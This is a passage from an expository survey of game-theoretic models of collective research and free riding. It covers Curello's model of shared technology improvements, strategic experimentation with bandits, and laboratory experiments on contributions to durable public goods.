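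Agents have to see each other's effort in time for its visibility to matter. Curello points out that his results would be unchanged if the agents learned everyone's past effort each time an improvement arrived. At a stock of 3.9, the report would probably come too late, because the improvement that triggered it would also have ended the research. This also distinguishes the result from Guéron's finding about smooth noise, since the reports would be perfectly accurate.

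Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, studied two players who act frequently and receive both sudden signals and continuously fluctuating ones. Both kinds of signal can support incentives by shifting future payoffs from one player to the other, but only sudden signals can also do so by destroying value for both. Strongly symmetric equilibria rule out shifting payoffs, so they have to rely on sudden signals.

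In a repeated game, even sudden signals help a symmetric group only if they are bad news, such as an accident that becomes more likely when somebody shirks. Curello's agents receive only good news, in the form of improvements, but he argues that the lack of bad news does not explain why punishment fails. He cites a result from Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate almost efficiently if they learn past actions at random dates, provided that this information keeps arriving as long as at least one of them cooperates. The same kind of report does not help in his game, because players in a repeated game can always withhold future cooperation, whereas a group that improves a technology eventually runs out of improvements worth making.

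### Rewarding whoever succeeds

Curello notes that the game has many asymmetric equilibria, some more efficient than the symmetric one. Agents cannot observe effort, but they can see who made each improvement, and they can do better if they reward that person by letting them rest.

Two agents in the example could follow a rule under which both work full time until the stock passes 1.3. The agent whose improvement carries the stock past that level then stops for good, and the other continues alone until the stock reaches 2.

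The agent left with the work is willing to do it, since a lone agent would do the same. The one who rests has no reason to help, because at these stocks the other's full-time research makes additional effort worth less than its cost. Before the stock passes 1.3, each agent wants to be the one whose improvement takes it past that level, because that agent can then expect an average payoff of 2.72, and the other 2.38. At a stock of 1, this advantage raises the return on full-time research to 1.21, compared with a cost of 1, so both agents work full-time instead of at 0.75.

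| Two agents at a stock of 1 | Average payoff | Share of efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly symmetric equilibrium | 1.75 | 80% |
| Successful agent rests | 1.92 | 87% |
| Upper limit for any equilibrium | 1.96 | 90% |
| Efficient benchmark | 2.20 | 100% |

The upper limit is the payoff from working full-time until the stock passes 2. The reward rule comes close to this limit, and both agents expect to gain from it when they start. They cannot reward each other for working beyond the single-agent level, because nobody will be working afterward and a right to rest will then be worth nothing.

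The rule helps only with the slow pace of research, so it helps large groups less. With ten agents, the average payoff in any equilibrium is at most 2.72, however the agents divide the work, compared with an efficient payoff of 8.09.

### Why patience does not help

In the example, agents stop at the same fraction of the efficient level however patient they are, although a folk theorem would lead one to expect patient agents to solve the problem. Greater patience raises the single-agent level, which equals λ, because an improvement becomes worth more relative to the time it takes, but it raises the efficient level, nλ, in the same proportion. Two agents therefore always stop at half the efficient level, and ten agents at a tenth.

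Welfare does not catch up either. For any starting stock below the single-agent level, the payoff from full-time work up to that level, as a share of the efficient payoff, is

(1 + λ)/(1 + nλ) × e^(λ(n − 1)/(1 + nλ)).

This is the most any equilibrium could achieve. It falls as λ rises, approaching e^(1 − 1/n)/n, which is about 82 per cent for two agents and 25 per cent for ten. The next table compares this limit with the symmetric equilibrium for a starting stock of 1.

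| Arrival rate relative to the discount rate | Two agents, symmetric equilibrium | Two agents, upper limit | Ten agents, symmetric equilibrium | Ten agents, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 22% | 34% |
| 10 | 69% | 84% | 16% | 27% |
| 100 | 64% | 83% | 14% | 25% |
| Approaching infinity | 64% | 82% | 14% | 25% |

Patient agents do more research than impatient ones and end up with a better technology. But they fall further short of what they could achieve, because the efficient plan is also more ambitious when agents are patient, and most of the additional improvements lie beyond the point where self-interested agents stop doing research.

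*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who repeat the same task forever. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation. But if the interest rate is already low, letting partners change their actions more often, or reporting results to them sooner, reduces those possibilities. With perfect monitoring, all three changes are equivalent.

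Economists have also proved folk theorems for games in which a stock or some other state changes over time, even when players observe one another imperfectly. These theorems typically require that play can move from any state to any other, so that a group can always return to a state where cooperation is valuable. But a technology that only improves never returns to an earlier state. Each improvement leaves the agents with less future cooperation that they can threaten to withhold. In the symmetric equilibrium it also reduces effort, sometimes so much that a small improvement leaves everyone worse off.

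## When a small improvement leaves everyone worse off

In the worked example, ten agents each expect a payoff of 1.91 when the quality of their technology is 0.19. Raising the quality to 1 lowers each agent's expected payoff to 1.75, although it raises the efficient payoff. Curello calls such improvements detrimental. They make the technology more rewarding to use, so the agents spend much less time improving it further.

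### How the payoff falls

The ten agents research full time up to a stock of 0.19 and stop at 2. Between these levels, each agent's equilibrium payoff is

v(x) = 2 − x/2 + x²/4,

which falls until the stock reaches 1 and then rises.

| Stock | Total effort, ten agents | Payoff per agent, ten agents | Efficient payoff, ten agents | Payoff per agent, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.90 | 7.72 | 1.47 |
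| 0.19 | 10 | 1.91 | 7.79 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 2.92 | 1.81 | 7.90 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.75 | 8.09 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 1.81 | 8.29 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 8.49 | 2.00 |

The ten agents wait an average of 0.05 units of time for the next improvement at a stock of 0.19, and 0.6 at a stock of 1. While they wait at a stock of 1, they earn 0.92 per unit of time instead of nothing, but this does not make up for the longer delay. If all ten kept working full time until the next improvement, their payoff at a stock of 1 would be 2.14, so the harm comes entirely from the cut in effort.

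The payoff formula shows the same trade-off. While agents divide their time, the next improvement raises their payoff by x/2 on average, and the payoff averages 3 when research ends. Today's payoff is therefore 3 minus half the expected sum of the stocks at which the group will wait for an improvement. Starting from 0.19, the group needs 2.8 more improvements on average, and the stocks at which it waits add up to 2.17, so the payoff is 3 − 1.09 = 1.91. Starting from 1, it needs only two more, but the stocks add up to 2.5, so the payoff is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75.

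At a stock of 0.19, 80 per cent of improvements harm the agents, who gain only if the new stock is above 1.81. Research is still worthwhile because the other 20 per cent bring large gains. Curello proves that in this equilibrium improvements do not, on average, lower payoffs at any stock.

A group that falls behind can therefore be better off than one that moves ahead. Suppose two separate groups of ten each have a stock of 0.19, and one makes an improvement that raises its stock to 1. The other group then has a 92 per cent chance of making the next improvement, which would raise its stock to 1.19 on average. Curello suggests that an investor might for this reason prefer a promising young technology to one that is already profitable.

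### When the effect disappears

Curello shows that an improvement can be harmful in the model only if the cost of effort rises with the stock and improvements vary in size. If either feature is absent, every improvement is beneficial.

While agents divide their time, their payoff is the average payoff after the next improvement minus the marginal cost of effort divided by λ. In the worked example, the subtracted term is x/2, which grows as the technology improves. If the cost of effort doesn't depend on the stock, the term instead shrinks as the stock grows, because agents work less and their marginal cost falls. At very high stocks, nobody works and a better technology raises payoffs. Working backwards from there shows that payoffs rise with the stock throughout.

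Suppose instead that the cost rises with the stock but every improvement adds 1. At a stock of 0.5, the ten agents have a payoff of 1.50. The next improvement raises it to 1.75, and the one after that raises it to 2.50, at which point research ends. Improvements raise payoffs on average, and since they are all the same size here, each one raises payoffs.

At a stock of 0.5, the payoff is 1.81 with exponential sizes and 1.50 with fixed sizes, so fixed sizes are not better for the group overall. Curello finds that making sizes more variable, without changing their average, increases equilibrium effort when payoffs are linear. It also increases payoffs if the group is large enough. Agents in such a group gain from the chance of a large improvement, even though many of the smaller ones hurt them.

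The stock must also move in jumps. Suppose two identical groups have stocks that grow smoothly with effort and face the same continuous random shocks, but one group starts slightly ahead. Its members work less, so its lead shrinks, but it can never fall behind, because if the two stocks met, both groups would behave identically from then on. The leading group always has at least as high a stock and never works harder, so it is better off at every date. With random jumps, the group behind can overtake the leader, so its extra effort may be worth more than the lead.

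In Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv's model, as Curello describes it, group members search together, each discovery builds on earlier ones, and the marginal cost of searching rises with progress. Members decide when to leave for good and exploit the best discovery so far. Progress still always raises payoffs because discoveries are arbitrarily small, so the result does not conflict with Curello's. It suggests that a rising cost of effort does little harm as long as the group can advance in tiny steps.

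Boli Xu's *Strategic exits in stochastic partnerships: the curse of profitability* (2026), which cites Curello, studies partners who can leave. Curello's agents can reduce their effort but always remain in the group.

### Why large groups are more exposed

Group size does not affect the payoff once agents divide their time, but a larger group does better at low stocks, where members give up little by doing research and everybody works. At a stock of 0.19, the expected payoff is 1.91 for each member of a group of ten and 1.53 for each member of a pair. At a stock of 1, it is 1.75 for both. Raising the stock from 0.19 to 1 therefore hurts the larger group but helps the pair.

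Even the pair has a small range in which improvements do harm. Its payoff falls from 1.754 at a stock of 0.88, where full-time work ends, to 1.750 at a stock of 1. With exponential sizes and a low enough starting stock, harmful improvements are possible whenever

n > 1 + (λ − 1/λ)/2.

At λ = 2, this includes every group of two or more agents. At λ = 10, it includes only groups of at least six, and at λ = 100, only groups of at least 51. Patience acts like a higher λ, so it protects small groups from the effect but not large ones.

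When improvements are rare and large, the risk can last until research ends. If λ is 0.5 and improvements average 4, the stopping point is 2. Ten agents at a stock of 1 have a payoff of 3.25, and an improvement that takes the stock to 1.9 cuts this to 2.10. With λ below 1, every improvement that leaves the stock between the full-time range and the stopping point is harmful, and only the last one helps. In this example, 78 per cent of improvements made at a stock of 1 are large enough to end research.

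Curello also considers a technology with frequent small refinements and occasional breakthroughs. Five agents each produce improvements at rate 10 when they work full time. Of these, 99 per cent are refinements averaging 0.01, and 1 per cent are breakthroughs that add 5. As the stock rises from 0.19 to 0.50, the equilibrium payoff falls from 0.95 to 0.56. The agents work mainly in the hope of a breakthrough, and each refinement means they must give up more to keep looking for one.

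For more general payoffs, Curello gives a condition under which the risk persists until research ends. It compares the benefits of a small improvement just before that point with the resulting rise in the marginal cost of effort. If the condition holds for one group, it also holds for any larger group with the same costs and benefits.

These results describe the strongly symmetric equilibrium. If the ten agents could see one another's effort in real time, they could sustain full-time research until the stock passed 2. Their payoff under that rule would rise from 2.62 at a stock of 0.19 to 2.72 at a stock of 1, so the improvement would help them.

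### Throwing improvements away

Suppose an agent who makes an improvement sees its size before anyone else learns of it, and can discard it. A planner would never discard an improvement, because better technology can only help a group that works efficiently. Self-interested agents discard improvements that would lower their payoff, and Curello proves that this makes everyone better off.

In a strongly symmetric equilibrium, all agents have the same payoff at any given stock. The finder keeps an improvement if that payoff is higher at the new stock than at the old one, which is exactly when the other agents would want it kept.

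The agents' interests can differ in asymmetric equilibria. Under one rule for two agents, whoever takes the stock past 1.3 may rest while the other continues alone. At a stock of 1, each has an average payoff of 1.92. If one finds an improvement that takes the stock to 1.31, the finder's payoff rises to 2.25 and the other's falls to 1.59. The finder would adopt the improvement, but the other would rather it were discarded.

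In the symmetric equilibrium, the option to discard improvements also makes research more attractive. An agent no longer risks lowering everyone's payoff by finding a small improvement, and harmful improvements found later will not be adopted either. At every stock, effort and payoffs are therefore at least as high as when agents must disclose everything. If no improvement would be harmful, agents discard nothing and the two equilibria are the same.

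To see how selective agents become, take forty agents at a stock of 0.1. An agent with payoff v keeps a find only if it raises the stock above v. If v is at least 2, research ends after such a find. The chance that a find is large enough is e^(−(v − x)), and one that is large enough exceeds v by 1 on average. Full-time research therefore yields 2e^(−(v − x)) per unit of time and costs x. Agents who divide their time are indifferent, so

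v = x + ln(2/x),

which is 3.10 at a stock of 0.1. The agents discard 95 per cent of what they find and wait for an improvement of at least 3. Their total effort rises from 19 to 31.

| Payoff per agent at a stock of 0.1 | Ten agents | Forty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium, forced disclosure | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| Symmetric equilibrium, agents may discard | 2.30 | 3.10 |
| Upper limit for any equilibrium with forced disclosure | 2.61 | 2.89 |
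| Efficient benchmark | 7.75 | 29.8 |

The group of forty does better with the option to discard finds than under any agreement about effort it could sustain with forced disclosure. Every such agreement ends research once the stock passes 2, so the final stock averages 3 and no agent can expect more than that. Agents who discard small finds can end up with a much better technology, because they adopt only large ones.

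Curello proves that this ranking holds in large enough groups if a single find has a high enough chance of exceeding the average final outcome under forced disclosure. That requires a low starting stock or finds that vary widely in size. In the worked example, the starting stock must be below 0.11. At a stock of 0.1, the group of ten is too small for the proof to apply, but discarding still raises its payoff by a fifth.

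Even forty agents who discard get only about a tenth of the efficient payoff. Discarding weakens the incentive to slow down after small improvements, but each agent still ignores how their research benefits the other 39.

### Keeping improvements secret

A firm with an unwelcome discovery would probably hide it instead of destroying it. Curello shows that the equilibrium outcome is the same as with discarding if agents can hide their discoveries but cannot build on them in secret. A discovery that was not worth disclosing when it was made does not become worth disclosing later, because the public stock, and so everyone's effort, stays the same until somebody makes a disclosure.

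In a 2021 draft, Curello also let agents refine hidden improvements, so an agent can combine several small finds and disclose the total. This introduces two kinds of waste. Agents forgo the benefits of what they hide, and they may duplicate one another's work because different agents' hidden finds do not add up.

With linear payoffs, no strongly symmetric equilibrium exists in which agents disclose everything immediately. Curello instead constructs an equilibrium in which every agent works in secret until one agent's total exceeds a common cutoff, which changes over time. That agent then discloses and all research stops, so open-ended research resembles a project with a definite end. Despite the waste, average payoffs are higher than in the symmetric equilibrium with forced disclosure if the group is large enough and the sizes of improvements are uncertain enough.

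Partners also hide success in Campbell and colleagues' model of deadlines, and their successes are complements, so one partner's success does not make another's redundant. In Curello's model, concealment depends on the sizes of improvements being random, and agents conceal nothing in equilibrium if every improvement has the same value.

Firms that hide research from their partners may therefore be protecting the partnership's incentives. But they may also want a private advantage, a motive absent from Curello's model because its agents do not compete. An outsider would have to know what the firms hide to tell these motives apart. Agents in the model hide small advances and disclose large ones, whereas a firm seeking an advantage over its partners has most reason to hide the large ones.

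### Evidence from collective invention

Robert Allen introduced the term "collective invention" in 1983 to describe how nineteenth-century English ironmakers openly shared what they learned about furnace design. Curello cites later accounts of shared innovation in steel, semiconductors and biotechnology to motivate the model. These accounts support the assumption that firms often improve a common technology, but they are weaker evidence that small improvements do harm.

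Allen's own case lacks one of the necessary features. The ironmakers learned mostly from furnaces they were building anyway, so improving the technology took little time or money away from using it. Furnaces also became taller and hotter gradually over several decades. In Curello's model, progress should help everyone when research costs are low and improvements come in small, steady steps.

Accounts of firms turning from shared to private research are closer to Curello's model. Peter Meyer (2003), whom Curello quotes, writes that once an industry is profitable, "the collective invention process evaporates", and Walter Powell and Eric Giannella (2010) describe a similar shift. But both connect the shift to falling uncertainty about the technology. In Curello's model, the prospects for the next improvement never change, and agents slow down because using the technology becomes more rewarding.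 Private research can be treated in the model as one way of using the shared technology, but the two explanations are then harder to distinguish.

Neither account shows that firms became worse off. The firms Meyer describes had entered a profitable industry, and shared research could fall whether an improvement harmed or helped them. A direct test would measure how partners' expected profits respond to news of a minor shared advance. Curello's model predicts that profits can fall after a minor advance and rise after a major one, with joint research slowing in both cases.

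Curello's closest evidence on harm comes from non-profit organisations. Graham Dover and Thomas Lawrence (2012) observe that "successful past innovation can act as brakes on new ideas". Curello says only that the model may explain this observation. Dover and Lawrence attribute it to complacency, structural barriers and an unwillingness to question the status quo. None of these is the cost that drives Curello's result, and all three could slow down an organisation that shared nothing with others.

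## Working for a breakthrough that may be impossible

Curello's agents always know how likely their next attempt is to succeed, but a group testing a new drug does not, because the drug may be useless. If everybody can see the results, each failed trial makes them all more pessimistic, and the accumulated evidence is a shared stock. Agents can then free ride on information by letting others run the costly trials. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) began the study of these games of strategic experimentation.

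### How failure lowers the belief

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified the problem by assuming that a single success proves a risky activity is good. Each of N agents divides their time between a safe activity, which pays s per unit of time, and the risky one, which is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. If it is good, full-time effort produces payoffs that arrive at rate λ and average g per unit of time, where g is greater than s. If it is bad, it never pays. Everyone sees all actions and results, so after the first success all agents switch permanently to the risky activity.

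Let p be the agents' belief, meaning the probability they assign to the risky activity being good. Suppose they devote a total effort of K to it for a short time dt and nobody succeeds. This happens with probability 1 − Kλdt if the activity is good and with certainty if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds p/(1 − p) therefore shrink by the factor 1 − Kλdt, and the belief changes at the rate

dp/dt = −Kλp(1 − p).

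After a total effort of E without success, the odds that the breakthrough is possible are e^(−λE) times what they were at the start. The belief depends only on total effort, not on who did the work or how quickly.

### The two stopping beliefs

An agent who spends more time on the risky activity gives up s − gp per unit of time on average. In return, successes arrive at rate λp, and the first one raises the agent's payoff from s to g forever, which is worth (g − s)/r at discount rate r. An agent working alone stops when the cost equals this benefit:

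s − gp = λp(g − s)/r.

The planner counts the benefit to all N agents and stops when

s − gp = Nλp(g − s)/r.

In the worked example, s = 1, g = 2, λ = 1 and r = 1. The planner's condition becomes 1 − 2p = Np, so the efficient stopping belief is 1/(N + 2). A single agent stops at a belief of 1/3.

Keller and colleagues show that in the only symmetric Markov equilibrium, where effort depends on the current belief, the group also stops at the belief where a single agent would stop, whatever the group's size. In the table, the initial belief is one half, and the gain is each agent's payoff minus the payoff from the safe activity alone.

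| | One agent | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient stopping belief | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Equilibrium stopping belief | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of giving up on a good activity, efficient plan | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Chance of giving up on a good activity, equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equilibrium share of the efficient gain | 100% | 77% | 43% |

Ten agents together collect no more evidence than one agent would alone. At the belief where the planner would stop, the agent who runs another trial gains only a tenth of what it costs, so nobody runs it.

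The agents also work too slowly. The planner has everybody work full time until the stopping belief, whereas the agents start dividing their time once the belief falls to 46 per cent in a group of two, or 49 per cent in a group of ten. At a belief of 40 per cent, each agent spends 14 per cent of their time on the risky activity in the group of two and 1.5 per cent in the group of ten. They work slowly partly because of dynamic free riding. When one agent works without success, the others become more pessimistic and work less. If that agent rests instead, the others stay optimistic enough to do some of the missing work.

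In a model where results fluctuate continuously, Bolton and Harris found an encouragement effect, in which an agent continues a little beyond the single-agent belief in the hope of drawing the others back in. Keller and Rady's *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) states two conditions for this effect: the extra work must make the others more likely to resume, and their later work must be valuable to the agent who went first. The second condition fails when one success reveals everything, because the successful agent has nothing left to learn. The effect also disappears when agents do not discount the future, according to Keller and Rady's *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019).

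### Taking turns

Agents waste less time in asymmetric equilibria. In one such equilibrium of the two-agent example, both work full time until the belief falls to 45.8 per cent. One agent then works alone until the belief reaches 43.6 per cent, and the other works alone from there to 33.3 per cent. Together they obtain 87 per cent of the efficient gain, compared with 77 per cent in the symmetric equilibrium. Only the agent who rests at the end is better off than under symmetry. The other gains 0.143, slightly less than the 0.147 that each agent gets in the symmetric equilibrium.

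This is the least equal equilibrium of its type, and Keller and colleagues prove that it is also the least efficient. If the agents share the solitary work more evenly, both are willing to work full time for longer. But if they swap roles only finitely many times, one of them must run the last trial, and that agent stops at the single-agent belief.

With infinitely many swaps, no agent is ever last. The agents take shorter and shorter turns, and the group can come arbitrarily close to the efficient amount of evidence, although it still collects the evidence too slowly. Keller and colleagues compare this with the shrinking instalments in Marx and Matthews's game. If an agent skips a turn, the belief stays too high for the next agent's turn to begin, which acts as a punishment.

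Hörner and colleagues regard these equilibria as a quirk of continuous time. Suppose one success is conclusive and agents can change their actions only at fixed intervals, however short. Then in every equilibrium, trials stop once the belief falls below the level at which a single agent would stop.

### Punishing an agent who stops

In Hörner and colleagues' equilibria, players stop working if they see someone rest too early. When one success is conclusive, this threat cannot extend the search past the belief at which a single agent would stop, but it can keep everyone working full time until then. In the worked example, the share of the efficient gain rises from 77 to 92 per cent for the pair and from 43 to 65 per cent for the group of ten.

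Whether punishment can also extend the search depends on how news arrives. Suppose the agents act in short rounds and the belief is just above the planner's stopping point. If rounds become a hundred times shorter, an agent who rests for one round saves a hundred times less effort. But when results fluctuate continuously, the typical movement in the belief becomes only ten times smaller, so continued cooperation still has a good chance of raising the belief to where the search is valuable. An agent who rests gives up that chance and saves almost nothing, so the group can come arbitrarily close to the efficient payoff.

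If good news comes in jumps, its probability during a round shrinks in proportion to the round's length, as does the effort saved. The threat must then depend on what happens after good news. Once the belief exceeds the single-agent stopping point, an agent would want to continue even if the others quit, so the others cannot stop the search completely. Full efficiency requires that a success at the planner's stopping belief raise the group's belief no higher than the single-agent stopping point.

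Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players in which a good activity produces successes at rate 1 and a bad one at rate 0.2. The planner stops when the belief that the activity is good falls to 27 per cent, and a single player stops at 45.5 per cent. One success at 27 per cent would raise the belief to 65 per cent, which is too large a jump for full efficiency. In the best equilibrium, the players stop at 39.9 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent in the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

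In a nearly identical example, payoffs also contain a faint continuous signal about whether the activity is good. The best equilibria then get arbitrarily close to the planner's outcome, however little the signal reveals per unit of time. This result holds only in the limit of very short rounds, and Hörner and colleagues warn that other ways of dividing time into rounds might lead to different predictions.

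With jumps, larger groups and more patient players can reach efficiency more easily. A success always multiplies the odds by the same factor. A larger group lowers the planner's stopping point but not a single player's, so a success at the planner's stopping point is more likely to leave the belief in the range where a complete stop is credible.

### When nobody sees who works

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies teams whose members cannot observe each other's effort on a project that may never succeed. They found that free riding leads members to delay effort as well as reduce it. Effort declines but never stops while the project remains unfinished, and larger teams take longer to succeed.

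For example, suppose a success ends the project and is worth 3 to each of two agents, whoever achieves it. Full-time effort costs an agent 1 per unit of time and, if the project is feasible, produces a success at rate 1. The discount rate is 0.1, and the initial belief p that the project is feasible is one half. A single agent would stop when 3p = 1, at a belief of one third. The planner has both agents work full time for 0.8 units of time and stops when 6p = 1, at a belief of one sixth.

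Consider an agent who postpones a unit of effort by a short time dt while the other works at rate a. With probability pa·dt, the other succeeds in the meantime and the agent saves the cost of 1. Postponing also delays an expected net benefit of 3p − 1, which costs 0.1(3p − 1)dt in interest. Agents who are willing to spread their effort over time must be indifferent between the two, so

a = 0.1(3 − 1/p).

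The agents behave as in a war of attrition, except that they become less hopeful as they wait. Each works at rate 0.10 when they put the chance that a breakthrough is possible at 50 per cent, 0.05 at 40 per cent and 0.014 at 35 per cent. As effort falls, the agents learn more slowly, so their belief approaches one third without reaching it and effort never stops completely.

If the project is feasible, the pair eventually succeeds half the time, compared with 80 per cent under the efficient plan, and each agent gets 63 per cent of the efficient payoff. In a larger group, each agent waits for more people, so total effort at a given belief is lower. This fits Bonatti and Hörner's finding about team size.

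Bonatti and Hörner also found that deadlines help, because agents near a deadline have little time left to wait for somebody else to do the work. If the two agents in the example must abandon the project at date 0.26, there is an equilibrium in which both work full time until then. With a later deadline, they would no longer be willing to work full time from the start. The deadline at 0.26 raises the payoff only from 63 to 64 per cent of the efficient level. Successes come much sooner, but a feasible project now succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. The deadline in Georgiadis's project with visible progress did far better because the team knew how much work remained.

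Better monitoring does not necessarily help. If the two agents can see each other's effort and respond only to the shared belief, each works at rate 0.015 instead of 0.10 when the belief is one half, and the payoff drops to 26 per cent of the efficient level. This happens because an agent who visibly rests keeps the other hopeful and working, whereas hidden rest leaves the other's belief falling at the same rate. Agents could still benefit from seeing each other's effort if they used the information to punish, as in Hörner and colleagues' equilibria.

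The type of news matters here too. In Bonatti and Hörner's *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, agents learn from public breakdowns, which prove that the activity is bad. Welfare is then higher when agents can observe each other's actions, because when actions are hidden, agents randomise over when to stop and end up with different beliefs.

### When agents see the work but not its results

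In all of these models, agents see one another's successes. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, reversed Bonatti and Hörner's assumption by making actions public and results private. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe activity and a risky one. If results are public, every Nash equilibrium has the number of trials a single agent would choose, which is generally too few. That conclusion no longer holds when results are private.

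An agent who has succeeded will continue with the risky activity forever, so persistence may be a sign of success. An agent whose trials have all failed therefore also has a reason to persist, because the other agent may take the extra trial as good news and run one as well. The first agent then learns from that trial without having to run it. In Campbell and colleagues' model, partners conceal success to keep others working, whereas here they conceal failure.

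For example, suppose each trial costs 1 and, if the activity is good, succeeds 30 per cent of the time and yields 2 on average before its cost. Each agent moves once per round, the discount factor is 0.5 per round, and the initial belief that the activity is good is 80 per cent. Renault and colleagues' formulas give the following numbers for the case where every trial fails.

| | Total trials before both agents stop |
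|---|---|
| Public results | 5 |
| Efficient plan | 6 |
| Private results | 10 |

With private results, there is an equilibrium in which each agent runs five trials. During these rounds, neither learns anything from seeing the other continue, because each would continue whether or not it had succeeded. In the sixth round, an agent continues only if it has succeeded, so each learns how the other did. The planner would have pooled the failures as they occurred and stopped after six failures in total.

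Renault and colleagues explain why the group does not stop too early. They calculate an encouragement cut-off, the lowest belief at which an agent would run one trial to obtain the results of two. In the example, this is 41.6 per cent, between the single-agent cut-off of 43.5 per cent and the planner's 36.7 per cent. Suppose both agents were about to stop for good while an unsuccessful agent's belief was still above 41.6 per cent. That agent could run one more trial, and the other would take it as proof of success and run a trial too. The first agent would gain from this, so the group cannot stop at that point in equilibrium.

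In the equilibria they consider, the total number of trials is at most one below the efficient number and never more than twice it. They also show that the total can come arbitrarily close to this upper bound. These bounds apply to the number of trials, not to welfare, which also depends on how soon each agent learns of the other's success.

The bounds apply to equilibria without randomisation in which agents assume that anyone who chooses the safe activity has not yet succeeded. For some parameter values, no such equilibrium exists. A weaker result covers every Nash equilibrium: agents run at least as many trials as they would with public results, and they eventually stop if the activity is bad.

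The agents must also be unable to communicate except through costly trials. Renault and colleagues use discrete time because agents able to switch activities for an instant could signal their results almost for free. They report that Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) allowed free communication in an otherwise similar game and found that agents can reach the socially optimal amount of experimentation if they start out optimistic enough. An agent who knows that the activity is good has no reason to lie about it, so the remaining difficulty is deciding how long the agents should wait before sharing their results.

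## What people do in laboratory versions of these games

Most of the games discussed so far have more than one equilibrium, so economists have used experiments to find out which ones people play. In the experiments closest to the theory, students play for real money and contribute to a shared stock. They usually give more than purely self-interested players would, especially at the start, and the extra giving lasts longer if nobody can take contributions back.

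### Building a durable stock

Battaglini and colleagues tested their durable-good game on 129 students at the California Institute of Technology and Columbia University. In six sessions, students played in groups of three with an income of 20 units each per period, and in four they played in groups of five with 16 units each. Students could withdraw contributions in half of the sessions. After each period, the experimenters rolled a die, and the match continued with probability 0.75, which has the same effect on incentives as a discount factor of 0.75. Each student played ten matches, each with a new group, and saw what every group member contributed.

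This design can distinguish between the two main theories. Under Markov play, the stock should be larger when players cannot make withdrawals, whereas in the best history-dependent equilibrium it should be at least as large when they can.

When withdrawals are allowed, a group of three students can sustain a stock of about 520 units by threatening to consume it. Without withdrawals, they can only threaten to stop giving. Above 64 units, a permanent extra unit is worth v < 1 to its giver, so each student gives only if the other two will give in return. The instalment condition from Lockwood and Thomas's model, extended to three agents, requires 1 − v to be at most 0.75 × 2v, so v must be at least 0.4. Since v falls to 0.4 at a stock of 400 units, a symmetric instalment plan can approach that stock but not exceed it. For groups of five, the limits are about 1,330 units with withdrawals and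 1,020 without.

The table compares the median stock in periods 9 to 11 with the Markov prediction and with the stock a planner could build in ten periods. The welfare figures are calculated from the median stock in each period, assuming the stock stays constant after the tenth.

| | Median stock | Markov prediction | Planner's stock | Share of efficient welfare | Markov prediction for welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
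| Three students, withdrawals | 16 | 7 | 576 | 45% | 27% |
| Five students, withdrawals | 26 | 6 | 800 | 47% | 18% |
| Three students, no withdrawals | 306 | 44 | 576 | 91% | 52% |
| Five students, no withdrawals | 350 | 42 | 800 | 84% | 39% |

Stocks were much higher when students could not withdraw from them, as the Markov equilibrium predicts, and the difference was statistically significant in each of the first ten periods. But students in this irreversible case accumulated far more than the equilibrium predicts. Their stock was about half of the planner's, and they obtained most of the efficient welfare because the early units are worth the most and students built those quickly.

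When students could make withdrawals, the final stock was close to the Markov prediction, but it did not follow the predicted path. Groups of three were predicted to build 7 units in the first period and then stop. Their median stock instead reached 29 units after one period and 40 after two, then fell to 20 in the third and 11 in the fifth. Withdrawals made up 28 per cent of all decisions in groups of three and 36 per cent in groups of five. The students' welfare was well above the prediction because they benefited from the larger stock before it shrank.

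In the irreversible treatment, a self-interested student who responds only to the stock would give nothing once it exceeded 64 units. The median group of three had 92 units after two periods, yet the median student gave 15 of their 20 units in each of the first four periods and still gave 4.5 in the tenth.

This decline resembles the one in static public-good experiments, where, according to Battaglini and colleagues, contributions typically start at 40 to 60 per cent of the efficient level and fall to between 10 and 20 per cent after ten rounds. When the good is durable and nobody can withdraw it, the group keeps the benefits of its early contributions even after people start to give less.

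The long-run figures come from few observations, because a match lasted only four periods on average. When withdrawals were possible, 11 groups of three and six groups of five reached the ninth period.

Groups of five accumulated more than groups of three, whereas the Markov equilibrium predicts that larger groups accumulate slightly less. However, the groups of five also had a third more total income. When contributions were irreversible, their median stock was 44 per cent of ten periods' income, compared with 51 per cent for groups of three. The experiment therefore does not show that adding members would raise the stock if total income were held constant.

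### Did students respond only to the stock?

Students also seem to have responded to one another's past behaviour. At any given stock, they gave more if the group's average contribution had been high in the previous period. This effect was about five times as strong without withdrawals as with them. They gave less if the previous contributions had been unequal, which would make sense if they wanted to punish a free rider and could do so only by giving less to everyone.

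Battaglini and colleagues classified 79 per cent of students in the irreversible treatment, but only 27 per cent in the reversible treatment, as conditional cooperators, who give more when others have given more. The researchers have no good explanation for the difference. Conditional cooperation may be a deliberate strategy, imitation or a wish to return a favour.

Self-interested cooperation could explain the irreversible stocks, since a median of 306 is below the limit of about 400 for groups of three. But four groups whose match lasted 17 periods reached a median of 496, which is more than a symmetric instalment plan can support. At least some students probably cared about the other members' payoffs or misjudged their own interests.

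Confusion is a less likely explanation for the high stocks. It should decline with practice, but groups in the irreversible treatment accumulated more in the last five matches than in the first five. In the reversible treatment, experience made almost no difference.

To test the Markov assumption more directly, Battaglini and colleagues had 54 subjects play a one-period version of the reversible game. Each subject started with a stock between 0 and 35 units and received the usual payoff plus the amount the final stock would be worth if play continued in the Markov equilibrium. A player who responds only to the stock has the same incentives in both versions, but in the one-period version nobody can reward or punish others later.

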